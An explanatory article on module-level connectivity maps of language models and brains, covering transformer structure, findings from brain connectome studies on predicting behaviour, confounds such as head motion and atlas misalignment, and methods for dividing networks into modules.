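# Module-level connectivity maps of neural networks: what they predict about behaviour and when they mislead

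## Two ways to map a network, and three meanings of prediction

A module-level map of a neural network divides the network into a modest number of parts, or modules, and records the strength of the link between each pair, usually averaged over many inputs. The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers split the brain into regions, often a few hundred, correlate the regions' activity, and relate the resulting table of correlations to how people behave. Researchers can map a trained language model in the same way, with layers, attention heads, blocks of weights or groups of neurons as the modules. They can also make a different kind of map, the circuit, which follows one behaviour step by step through the few components that produce it.

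Someone auditing a model for safety might want either a module-level map, which covers the whole network coarsely, or a circuit, which covers one behaviour in detail but takes far more work per behaviour. Either is useful to the auditor only if it predicts something about what the model will do, and "predict" has at least three meanings here that people easily confuse.

### The parts of a transformer

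Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then repeatedly adds to that list. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. Each component of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the components affect one another through it.

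Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a weight for each token so far, extracts information from each one, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. At the word "it", for example, a head might bring in information about the noun that "it" stands for. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. A layer has several heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP, and a large model has dozens of layers.

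In a survey of research on the inner workings of such models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole arrangement as a sum. After three layers, the stream at a given position is

h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

where h₀ is the token's initial list of numbers, and a and m are the amounts that each layer's attention heads and MLP added. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because the form is additive, a transformer comes apart into modules fairly naturally: an analyst can single out one term, say m₂, and ask what the output would be without it. The terms do depend on one another, however. The heads of layer 3 take in a stream that already contains m₂, so removing m₂ changes a₃ and m₃ as well.

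### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

The smallest obvious module is a single neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and if changing its activity alters the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

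A toy case with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. The first concept sets the two neurons' activities to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87), which are three equally spaced directions. Multiplying the current activities by a concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a score for how strongly that concept is present. The first concept alone scores 1 on its own direction. The second or third alone scores −0.5 on that direction, and a cut-off at zero removes this false reading. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts without confusion, provided the concepts rarely occur together. If the second and third do occur together, the activities sum to (−1, 0) and each of those two concepts scores only 0.5 instead of 1. The first neuron's activity changes with all three concepts and the second's with two of them, so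 neither neuron represents a single concept.

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than neurons, most of them nearly at right angles, so any two interfere only a little. A feature is a direction that tends to stand for one concept. Researchers usually look for features with sparse dictionary methods, which describe the network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Neurons that mix concepts are common, but the mixing could have other causes, and some concepts do not seem to correspond to single directions.

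Like neurons, whole attention heads and MLP blocks mix roles. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, observes that they have interesting roles in specific behaviours but play "a multitude of unrelated roles" across the full range of text, which is why the paper uses features instead. A module-level map keeps the mixing in exchange for coverage, so the link between two layers averages over every job those layers do, including the many that an auditor does not care about.

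### What the Human Connectome Project set out to measure

The best-known effort to draw module-level maps of brains is the Human Connectome Project, which the US National Institutes of Health funded from 2010. A connectome is a matrix of the connections in a nervous system. According to *The Human Connectome Project* (Elam, Glasser and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the project's own researchers, the main consortium planned to scan 1,200 healthy adults aged 22 to 35, in families of twins and their siblings, and obtained good scans of about 1,100. The participants also took tests of memory, language, emotion and movement, among others. Van Essen, Ugurbil and colleagues (2012) set out the project's plan in *The Human Connectome Project*. A key objective was to understand how brain circuits differ from person to person and how those differences relate to behaviour, more than to describe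 a typical brain.

The scanners measure neural activity only indirectly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons but blur it over several seconds. The project recorded this signal in cubes 2 mm on a side, once every 0.72 seconds, during four resting runs of 14.4 minutes, producing 4,800 images of each brain. Van Essen and colleagues estimate that human cortex has about 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so one cube pools some 320,000 neurons, and a region on the finished map contains many cubes. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can’t Do with fMRI*, argues that the main limits come from the brain's organisation, so better scanners would not remove them. The signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and in some recordings from monkeys it stayed at full strength even when the neurons had stopped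 firing. A resting-state map, the project's most widely used kind, consists of correlations between such signals.

### Three kinds of link, and circuits

In neuroscience, a line between two modules can stand for an anatomical link, a statistical dependency or a causal interaction (Sporns, 2007, *Brain connectivity*). These are called structural, functional and effective links below. Two attention heads in a language model, one in layer 2 and one in layer 7, can illustrate all three.

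A structural link is a connection in the wiring, which is made up of nerve fibres in a brain and weights in a neural network. The layer 7 head takes its input from a stream that contains the layer 2 head's output, so there is always a path between them. The weights determine how much of that output the layer 7 head can pick up.

A functional link is a statistical association between two parts' activity, most simply a correlation. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that this definition assumes nothing about causes. The two heads' activity might correlate strongly because both respond to French text, even if the later head's weights filter out the earlier head's output.

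An effective link is the influence of one part on another. In a language model, a researcher can change the layer 2 head's output and record what happens in layer 7. This is rarely possible in a human brain. Friston and colleagues describe the usual substitute, in which researchers write down an explicit model of how the regions drive each other, fit it to the scans, and take the fitted coupling strengths as estimates. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the accuracy of the model.

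The wiring constrains the other links but does not determine them. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* (2009) states this for anatomical and effective connections in brains, and it holds for transformers too. The weights are fixed after training, but on one prompt the layer 7 head may draw heavily on what the layer 2 head added, and on the next it may attend to other tokens and use none of it. A map that averages over prompts does not show this difference.

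Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of a network's computational graph that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges represent information flowing from one node to another. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. One head records, at each token's position, which token came before it. When a token appears again, the other head uses those records to find what followed it the first time, and raises the probability of that token coming next. Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces a behaviour across a dataset of prompts, while others trace the features behind a single output on a single prompt.

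### What "the map predicts behaviour" can mean

Suppose an auditor has three language models and a map of each, with the same modules in every map. The auditor is interested in one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, and the link between modules A and B looks important. The numbers that follow are invented.

The map might predict *differences between systems*. In three models, the A–B link has strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the models refuse 60%, 75% and 90% of harmful requests, respectively. If the pattern held across many more models, the auditor could measure the link in a new one and estimate its refusal rate without sending it any harmful requests.

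It might predict *differences between inputs* to one system. The auditor runs a thousand prompts through the model that refuses 90% of the time. A and B are strongly active together on the prompts it refuses and quiet on those it answers. Their joint activity then predicts a refusal before the model produces a word.

The map might instead predict *the effect of a change*. The auditor uses the map to predict that removing A's contribution will cut refusals from 90% to 20%, then performs the ablation and counts the refusals.

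Success at one kind of prediction is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, the averaged link ranks the three models by refusal rate, but it has the same value for every prompt given to a model, so it cannot separate the prompts the model refuses from those it answers. That would require measuring the link on each prompt. The ranking also doesn't show what would happen if A were ablated. More safety training might separately cause both a stronger A–B link and a higher refusal rate. In that case, the three models could still refuse 60%, 75% and 90% of the time after A was removed.

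Sorting prompts can mislead in a similar way. Module A may respond to words about weapons, which are common in harmful requests, while module C responds to the same words and produces the refusal. A's activity then sorts the prompts very well, but removing A does not change the refusals. Even perfect sorting within each model would not explain why one model refuses more than another, because the models could have identical detectors and differ only in how strong a signal must be to trigger a refusal.

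The inference also fails in the other direction. All three models may depend on some early layer to produce any coherent text. Removing it would stop refusals along with all other coherent output, so the predicted effect is real and large. But if the layer is equally active on harmful and harmless prompts and equally strong in every model, it can't be used to sort the prompts or rank the models.

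An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because A may have mattered in the intact network and other parts may have made up for its loss. Barez and colleagues list this compensation, called the hydra effect, among the obstacles to controlling a model.

Brain studies that relate maps to behaviour mostly examine differences between systems, in this case people. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) define such work as the study of how common variation in brain structure or function is associated with variation in cognition or psychiatric symptoms. They distinguish it from studies of brain damage, interventions and changes within one person, which all tend to find larger effects.

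Research on language models more often concerns differences between inputs or the effects of changing the model. A probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text or the coming answer from a model's activity, distinguishes between inputs. It shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that even a probe that detects deceptive reasoning needs targeted interventions to rule out a false alarm. Circuit research relies on such interventions. Ameisen and colleagues checked their traced graphs by perturbing features in the original model and comparing the results with what the graphs implied. So when a neuroscientist and an AI researcher both report that connectivity predicts behaviour, they have usually tested different claims. An auditor who uses the neuroscientist's result to predict what an edit will do to one model does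 not yet have evidence for that prediction.

AI researchers have two large advantages over neuroscientists. The first is that they can record a network's wiring and activity exactly. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* (2025) points out that reliable, detailed wiring data require invasive experiments that can't be done in humans, and that until recently the nematode *C. elegans* was the only adult organism whose complete wiring was known. A language model's weights are its complete wiring, and researchers can store the activity of every neuron and head on every token directly, rather than inferring it from blood flow as fMRI does.

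The other advantage is that the researcher can alter any part. They can delete one head, run the same prompt again with everything else unchanged, and repeat this for every head. This lets them measure effective links directly, whereas a neuroscientist has to infer them through a model. Both advantages depend on access to the weights, which an outside auditor who can only send prompts and read the answers doesn't have.

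## What brain connectivity maps predict about people

Brain imaging researchers have long tested module-level maps against differences in people's behaviour. The best models predict cognitive test scores moderately well, even for people whose data weren't used to build them. Most individual links predict almost nothing. A link can also seem to predict behaviour for several reasons other than connection strength, such as head movement during the scan.

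### From an hour of rest to a test score

For example, one study predicted general intelligence from the Human Connectome Project's data. The researchers kept the 884 participants who had completed the tests and all four resting scans and had held their heads fairly still. They divided the cortex into 360 regions using a standard atlas, averaged the signal within each region, and correlated the signals of every pair of regions over nearly an hour of rest, which gave 360 × 359 / 2 = 64,620 links for each person.

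The behavioural score came from ten tests of memory, vocabulary, reasoning, mental speed and other abilities. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on the rest. A technique called factor analysis condenses this shared tendency into one number, which psychologists call general intelligence.

With far more links than people, an ordinary regression could fit every score perfectly and still be useless for anyone new. The researchers therefore discarded links that had little correlation with the score and fitted a model of the form

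predicted score = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + …

where each c is the strength of one link and each b is a weight. Their fitting method was close to ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so spreads the prediction over many links.

They then tested the model by fitting it on all families but one and predicting the scores of the family left out, repeating this for each of the 410 families. They had to leave out whole families because the project had recruited twins and siblings, and a model might otherwise do well by picking up a resemblance to a relative. They also adjusted the scores for age, gender, brain size, head motion and a change in the scanner's image-reconstruction software, using only the training families to estimate these adjustments.

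The predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.46, and the model accounted for about 20% of the variance in intelligence. That is a strong result for this field, but the model still predicts individual scores imprecisely. Its typical error was 89% of the error from guessing the average for everybody. On an IQ scale, with a standard deviation of 15 points, this would mean missing by about 13 points instead of 15.

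The result also depended on extensive testing and scanning. When the researchers used a single short reasoning test instead of all ten tests, the model accounted for only about 5% of the variance. With all ten tests but only half an hour of scanning, it accounted for 17% using the first day's scans and 7% using the second day's.

Estimates for the short reasoning test had fallen a long way by then. In an early release of the same data, with 118 participants, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.50. The group that reported this lowered its estimate to 0.22 once it had 606 participants. A reanalysis with similar methods but tighter controls lowered it further, to about 0.09. Better brain alignment and a better model raised it to 0.26.

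No single brain network was necessary for predicting general intelligence. The researchers sorted brain regions into seven networks and refitted the model on subsets of the links. The links within the best single network gave a correlation of 0.33. But the correlation stayed at 0.41 or higher when they removed any one network from the full map, and at 0.37 or higher when they removed any two, so the networks contained much of the same information.

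Removing a network in this sense only means deleting columns from a table. In the living brain, those regions had already influenced the others, and the remaining signals still reflect that influence. Damage to the frontal or parietal lobes is associated with lower intelligence, even though deleting the corresponding columns makes little difference to the predictions. Likewise, if a correlation map of a language model still predicts well without module A, the auditor has learned very little about what ablating A would do.

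### Why single links need thousands of people

A model that combines thousands of links can succeed even if each link alone is a weak predictor. Marek and colleagues measured how weak individual links are, using three datasets with about 50,000 people in all. Their main analysis covered 3,928 children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, a US project that recruited nearly 12,000 children aged 9 and 10. They computed about 11 million correlations between brain measures (functional links and cortical thickness) and 41 measures of cognition, mental health and background.

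The median correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.01. The strongest 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest one that held up in a separate group of children was 0.16. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so even the correlation of 0.16 explains only 2.6% of the variance between children, and one of 0.06 explains about 0.4%.

Small samples cannot measure effects of this size. The median study in one public archive of brain scans had 23 participants. With 25 participants, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation is plus or minus 0.52, so a link with a true value of 0.06 could come out between −0.46 and 0.58. Two research groups could each scan 25 people and, by chance, reach opposite conclusions about the same link.

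Tests of statistical significance make the problem worse. In a sample of 25, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to pass the usual threshold. If the true correlation is 0.06, the only estimates that pass are several times too large, and journals tend to publish those. A stricter threshold selects even more exaggerated estimates. When Marek and colleagues simulated replications with fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of significant correlations were significant again in a second sample of the same size. With nearly 2,000 people in each sample, 25% were. They calculated that a study would need about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, after correcting for the number of correlations tested.

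In the Human Connectome Project, much of the large apparent advantage of scanning people during a task came from the task's similarity to the test whose score the researchers wanted to predict. Activity in one network during a memory task correlated at 0.34 with cognitive ability, but people with higher ability also did better on the memory task. When Marek and colleagues accounted for accuracy on that task, the correlation fell to 0.14.

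These sample sizes apply to studies of natural differences between people. Twenty-five people are enough to draw a good average map, and repeated scans of one person give a precise map of that individual. Studies of brain damage, treatments or changes within one person can also be much smaller, because the effects are larger. An auditor who compares one link across a dozen language models has even fewer cases than the typical small brain study, and could detect only a far stronger relationship. Changing a module inside one model avoids this sample-size problem.

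### Combining links and scanning for longer

Combining many weak links improves prediction because their measurement errors partly cancel. In the ABCD data, the best single link correlated at 0.16 with crystallised intelligence (roughly, accumulated knowledge), while a model combining many links reached 0.39 in children it had not been trained on. The combined predictions are also more repeatable. When researchers used ten modelling methods to predict 61 outcomes from Human Connectome Project maps, all ten gave predictions with substantially higher test–retest reliability (agreement between repeated measurements) than the average single link. With the most reliable methods, reliability was mostly above 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement.

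A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in its sample. Marek and colleagues trained combined models whose predictions correlated, on average, at 0.46 with the scores of people in the training sample and at 0.17 with the scores of new people. The researchers took this gap as evidence that combined models need thousands of participants too.

In a published reply, *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) objected that nobody should judge a model on its own training data. When they shuffled the scores at random between people, leaving no real relationship to find, a model judged on its training data still reached a correlation of about 0.5. Cross-validation, which tests the model on people left out of the fitting, removed this bias.

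Using cross-validation and a form of ridge regression, Spisak and colleagues found that 75 to 500 people were enough to replicate predictions for five of the six measures they tried, including age, cognitive ability and memory. With the algorithm that Marek and colleagues had used, predictions replicated for three of the six. The data came from the Human Connectome Project, whose scans are unusually long and clean, and Spisak and colleagues warned against generalising too far. "Replicate" here means only that a significant correlation appeared again, and the size of that correlation can remain quite uncertain. The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that studies of single links need large samples, and Spisak and colleagues make a good case that a model that combines many links to predict a strong enough effect does not always need thousands of people.

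Longer scans also help. Marek and colleagues compared maps from two halves of each person's scanning data. Agreement between the maps was 0.39 in the UK Biobank (6 minutes of scanning per person), 0.48 in ABCD (20 minutes) and 0.79 in the Human Connectome Project (an hour). In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) predicted a general cognitive score with a correlation of 0.33 using 14-minute scans of 200 people. The correlation rose to 0.45 with 700 people scanned for the same time, and to 0.40 with 200 people scanned for 58 minutes each.

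They explain the difference by how errors combine when the model multiplies weights by link strengths. Estimates of the weights improve with the number of people, N, and estimates of each person's links improve with the scan time, T. In their derivation, the uncertainty of a prediction has two parts, which shrink as 1/N and 1/(N × T). The second part dominates when scans are short, so doubling the scan time helps almost as much as doubling the number of people. It is already small when scans are long, so accuracy then depends mainly on the number of people. A formula built on these two terms accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy, on average, across 76 measures from nine datasets.

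For scans of up to about 20 minutes, scanning more people and scanning each person for longer were nearly interchangeable ways to improve prediction accuracy. Because each new participant costs money to recruit and test, Ooi and colleagues found that 30-minute scans were on average the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, costing 22% less than 10-minute scans. The trade-off is more lopsided for language models, because running more text through a model is much easier than finding more models that differ in the right way. An auditor can therefore easily end up with very precise maps of very few systems.

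### Head motion can create a link or hide one

Even when a model predicts well in new people, part of its accuracy can come from something other than connections. Head motion is the best-known example. Movements of less than a millimetre alter the scanner's signal, tending to weaken the measured correlations between distant regions and strengthen those between near ones. In some early studies, autistic participants moved more than the others, and researchers mistook the effect of that movement for reduced long-distance connectivity in autism.

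Kay, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*, devised a test for this that examines one trait at a time. A trait such as body weight stays constant during a scan, while movement varies from second to second. They therefore split each child's scan into a stiller half and a more restless half, made a map from each, and subtracted one map from the other to cancel out whatever is stable about the child's brain. If the remaining difference varies with the trait, motion is distorting the trait's apparent links. A distortion in the same direction as the apparent relationship exaggerates it, and one in the opposite direction hides some of it.

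They applied the test to 45 traits in 7,270 ABCD children, after standard software had already cleaned the scans. Head motion exaggerated the links between brain connectivity and 19 traits and masked the links for 17, with some traits affected both ways in different parts of the brain. Discarding every image in which the head had moved by more than 0.2 mm cut the number of traits with exaggerated links from 19 to 1, but the number with masked links stayed at 17.

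A stricter motion limit of 0.1 mm reduced the masked traits to 9, but it also removed more than a third of the children. This changed the population under study. Boys moved more than girls, so the sample went from 52.6% boys to 51.6% girls.

Kay and colleagues found that how strongly a trait correlated with movement did not predict whether its links were exaggerated, so that correlation can't be used to pick out the affected traits. The Human Connectome Project's data were less affected, and the researchers found exaggeration in 9 of 76 traits before discarding any images. This gives some reassurance about the intelligence result, which came from an analysis that also excluded the most restless participants and adjusted for movement. Splitting the recordings would also work in language models for nuisances that vary within one model while the trait stays fixed, such as prompt length.

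### Drowsiness and the limits of short recordings

Longer scans do not make every trait easier to predict. Ooi and colleagues found that predictions of aggression improved steadily with more people but hardly at all with longer scans. When they shuffled the order of each person's scanning runs, their formula fitted the results better. This suggests that the relationship between the map and behaviour changed during the session, and a likely reason is that people became drowsy.

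Drowsiness is harder to deal with than motion because it is a real change in brain activity, and the map records it correctly. *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* (Laumann, Snyder and Gratton, 2024) reports that a third of supposedly awake participants enter light sleep within three minutes if their eyes are closed. The review covers 204 recent articles that tracked how functional links change during a scan. Only 8% had monitored alertness, and 46% had scanned people with their eyes closed.

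The danger is greatest when the groups being compared differ in alertness. Depression often disturbs sleep, so researchers may attribute differences in depressed participants' maps to rumination when the participants were only sleepier in the scanner. Researchers can check for this by recording something besides brain activity. Wang, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the Test-Retest Reliability of Resting State fMRI*, used variations in heart rate to separate periods of alertness from periods of sleepiness.

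Studies that track changes within a scan also have a more basic problem, because most of them compute each map from a window of only 30 to 120 seconds. In simulations by Laumann and colleagues, less than two minutes of data was not enough to reliably distinguish a true correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.7, and distinguishing 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes. Much of the apparent change from one window to the next is therefore probably sampling error.

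One experiment scanned nine people on ten days each, at rest and during several tasks. Stable differences between the people accounted for at least half of the variation in their connectivity maps. Task effects common to everyone accounted for about 5%, and task effects particular to one person for about 10%. Researchers can still train a classifier to recognise the task from the map, but the task effects are small compared with the differences between individuals. Maps of this kind are therefore much better suited to telling systems apart than to identifying what one system is doing on a given input.

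### Regions that lie in different places

A standard atlas uses the same boundaries for everyone, but people's functional regions differ in shape, size and position. The area of a given region can vary twofold or more between people. If someone's regions don't match the atlas, signals from neighbouring regions get mixed together, which looks like connectivity.

Suppose regions A and B have equally strong signals, a and b, that are uncorrelated in everyone. In one person, B extends across the atlas boundary and takes up 20% of the area labelled A. The average signal for A is then 0.8a + 0.2b, and its correlation with B's signal is 0.2 / √(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.24. In a person whose regions match the atlas, the correlation is zero. The two people differ only in where B lies, but on the map they appear to differ in how strongly A and B are connected, by an amount that would be large for this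 field.

Bijsterbosch, Woolrich and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions*, used Human Connectome Project data to measure how much the layout of people's functional regions affects their connectivity maps. They simulated scans in which everyone had the same link strengths and only the layout differed. Connectivity maps computed from these scans in the usual way reproduced up to 62% of the variance between people in the original maps, and were about as strongly related to behaviour as the originals.

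To test what each kind of information adds to the other, Bijsterbosch and colleagues removed from the links everything that the layout could account for. The links then no longer had a significant relationship with behaviour. When they did the reverse, the layout still had one. They note that these links came from group-level templates fitted to individuals, and that drawing boundaries separately for each person might yield links with information of their own. Links could also reflect changes within a person over time, which the analysis did not test.

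The intelligence prediction used the same brain-alignment method, which had not removed these differences in layout. Some of its 20% may therefore come from where people's brain regions lie. This doesn't make the prediction less accurate, but it may not be about connection strength, and someone who tried to raise a score by strengthening a link would be misreading the map.

### Finer maps and wiring diagrams

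Averaging over a whole region also discards information. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* compares maps at two levels of detail, using the links of one region at a time to predict general intelligence. The resting-state links accounted for 8.1% of the variance on average when each region had one averaged signal, and 19.8% when many points within each region had separate signals and were matched between people by function and not just by position. The finer map did better for all 360 regions, and the best single region accounted for 31.2%. Since the matching reduces differences in layout, this is also some evidence that layout isn't the only thing that makes such maps predictive.

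Each point on these finer maps still pools the activity of many neurons. Wiring diagrams of single cells, which exist for the nematode *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, avoid this pooling and have no atlas boundaries that could mix two cells' signals. But they record only structural links, so researchers still have to find out how strongly each connection acts and how the receiving cell responds. A diagram from a single animal also cannot show which differences in wiring go with differences in behaviour.

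## Choosing the modules

Brain researchers have to estimate where one region ends and the next begins, and a misplaced boundary can look like a difference in connectivity. In a language model, every part has a known location, but researchers still have to decide which parts to treat as one module. They can use the units that the designers built, group neurons by their weights, activity or effects on the output, or group features instead of neurons. This choice limits the rest of the analysis, because no later measurement can separate two jobs that share a module.

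### Units given by the architecture

The simplest modules are layers, attention heads and MLP blocks. Finding them takes no work, and everyone who maps the same model gets the same ones. A mixture-of-experts model also has experts, which are alternative MLPs that replace the single MLP in a layer. A small router sends each token to a few of them. An expert is a convenient module because the router's choices show exactly which tokens it processed.

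Using architectural units as modules assumes that the boundaries between them also separate functions. Training doesn't guarantee this, and heads, MLP blocks and layers do mix functions. Developers usually train mixture-of-experts models to use their experts about equally, which can spread one subject over several experts and put several subjects in one expert.

Comparing models is harder still. Two heads in the same layer could swap places, along with their weights, without changing the model's output. If a developer trains two models from different random starting points, there is no particular reason to expect head 5 of layer 7 to do the same job in both. Matching heads by position repeats the mistake of applying a standard atlas to a brain whose regions lie elsewhere. The problem is much smaller for two models fine-tuned from the same base, because both start with the base model's heads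 in the same positions.

### Community detection by hand

The alternative is to let data determine the groups. Analysts often do this by drawing a network of links between neurons and running community detection, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The usual score for a division is its modularity, Q. The documentation of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, gives the formula as

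Q = Σ [ L_c / m − γ (k_c / 2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the modules. Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L_c is the number inside module c, and k_c is the number of link ends attached to the module's nodes. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the module. The second is the share one would expect if the links were random but each node kept its number of links. The resolution γ sets how heavily the expected share counts, and is usually 1. For links of varying strength, sums of strengths replace the counts.

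Take six neurons. A, B and C all link to one another, as do D, E and F, and a single link connects C to D. There are 7 links and 14 link ends, three each at C and D and two at each of the others. A simple search starts with every neuron in its own module, where Q is −0.17, and repeatedly merges the pair of modules that raises Q most. A merger adds the number of links between the two modules divided by m, and subtracts γ times the product of their link ends divided by 2m², which is 98 here. With γ = 1:

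1. Merging A and B adds 1/7 − (2 × 2)/98 = 0.10. Merging C and D would add only 0.05, because they have more links and so are likelier to be connected by chance. E and F tie with A and B, so the search can start with either pair.
2. C joins A and B, adding 2/7 − (4 × 3)/98 = 0.16.
3. E and F merge, adding 0.10, and D joins them, adding 0.16.
4. Merging the two triangles would change Q by 1/7 − (7 × 7)/98 = −0.36, so the search stops.

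The result is two modules with Q = 0.36. Changing γ changes the answer, even though the links stay the same:

| Division | Q at γ = 0.2 | Q at γ = 1 | Q at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDEF | **0.80** | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| ABC, DEF | 0.76 | **0.36** | −0.64 |
| AB, C, D, EF | 0.23 | 0.03 | **−0.48** |
| Six single neurons | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.52 |

The best division has one module when the resolution γ is below 0.29, two up to 2.33, four up to 3.5, and six beyond that. The number of modules reported for a model therefore means little unless the resolution is also given.

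The best division also depends on the size of the network. Suppose the two triangles are a separate part of a larger network with 25 links in all. Merging them now changes Q by 1/25 − (7 × 7)/1,250, which is slightly above zero, so the search combines them even though the triangles themselves are unchanged. This effect is called the resolution limit. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) showed that maximising Q tends both to merge small modules and to split large ones, and that often no value of γ recovers the true division.

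Usually, no division of a network has a clearly higher modularity score than all the others. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) found that a network typically has an exponential number of structurally different divisions with scores very close to the best. *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection* (2026) reports that even rounding link strengths to two decimals instead of three can change which divisions tie for the highest score.

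The search method matters too. The popular Louvain algorithm moves single nodes between modules, treats each resulting module as one node, and repeats. A node that holds a module together can move away and leave the rest disconnected. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2019) reports tests in which up to 25% of Louvain's modules were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. The paper's Leiden algorithm adds a step that can split modules before the next round, and guarantees that the final modules are connected. It also works with a different score, the Constant Potts Model, which has no resolution limit. In that score, γ is a density threshold, and links should be denser than γ inside modules and sparser than γ between them.

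### Clusters from weights

Basing the links on weights takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model on any text. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, grouped the neurons of image classifiers this way and found that large classifiers separated into clusters more cleanly than 99 of 100 networks with the same weights shuffled. However, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of that study, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

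The method assumes that neurons with strong weights between them work together. It fails when a strong weight comes from a neuron that is rarely active on real text. It is also harder to apply to transformers, because a neuron in layer 2 affects one in layer 7 only through the residual stream. An analyst can estimate the link from how well the first neuron's output direction aligns with the second's input direction, but this ignores the effect of the layers in between. Researchers have still applied community detection to language models, for example to Llama 2 in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025).

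### Clusters from activity: independent component analysis

Grouping neurons by activity requires running the model on a large sample of text, and the resulting modules depend on that sample. The method also assumes that neurons that are active together belong in the same module.

One such method, independent component analysis (ICA), comes from brain imaging and separates mixed signals into their sources. If two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a mixture of the voices, and ICA recovers the voices by finding signals that are as statistically independent as possible. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) treated each neuron's activations across a sequence of tokens like a microphone's recording over time. ICA gave each neuron a weight for every source, and the neurons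 with large weights for a source formed a module. A neuron can have large weights for several sources, so these modules may overlap.

Liu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean an entry in an MLP's output, not in its larger hidden layer. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 9,216 of them. They fine-tuned it on several tasks and then masked some of its neurons. When they masked 15% of the neurons at random, its accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 92% to 91%. When they masked ten ICA modules, which together held under 2% of the neurons, it fell to 54%, close to chance. Accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 86% to 85% with the random mask and to 56% with the ICA mask.

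On the news task, the model depended heavily on some of the modules ICA found and very little on others. Masking one module of 36 neurons cut accuracy to 57%, while masking another of 72 neurons left it at 85%.

In two larger models that answered from prompts without fine-tuning, masking ten modules caused a more general failure. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the film reviews fell from 84% to 0%. A model that had lost only its ability to judge sentiment would still guess right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers. The masked neurons were essential, but the result does not show that they serve a particular function. A stricter control than a random mask would mask the same number of other neurons with similarly large activity.

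The researchers also did the reverse, keeping only the neurons in ICA modules and masking the rest. They conclude that about 10% of neurons are enough to maintain acceptable performance. For GPT-2, however, the share it took to come within one percentage point of the full model's score ranged from 8% on the easiest of eight tasks to 34% on the hardest. These figures are upper limits on what the tasks need, since another selection might do as well with fewer neurons.

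### Clusters from activity: iterative decoupling

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead assign every neuron to exactly one module, and sort the prompts into matching groups at the same time. A good division, in their definition, has neurons that are strongly active on their own module's prompts. They first rescale each neuron's activity so that neurons are comparable, then average its size over the tokens of each prompt. Their objective is

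L = ξ × B, with B = K / Σ 1/(n_k s_k)

where ξ is the average activity over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt in the same module, K is the number of modules, and module k has n_k neurons and s_k prompts. B keeps the modules from becoming too unequal. With 20 neurons and 20 prompts, two modules of ten neurons and ten prompts each give B = 100. If one module has 19 of each and the other has one of each, B falls to about 2.

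Their algorithm, IterD, starts from an ordinary clustering. It holds the prompt groups fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L. It then holds the neurons fixed and does the same with the prompts, alternating between the two steps until nothing moves.

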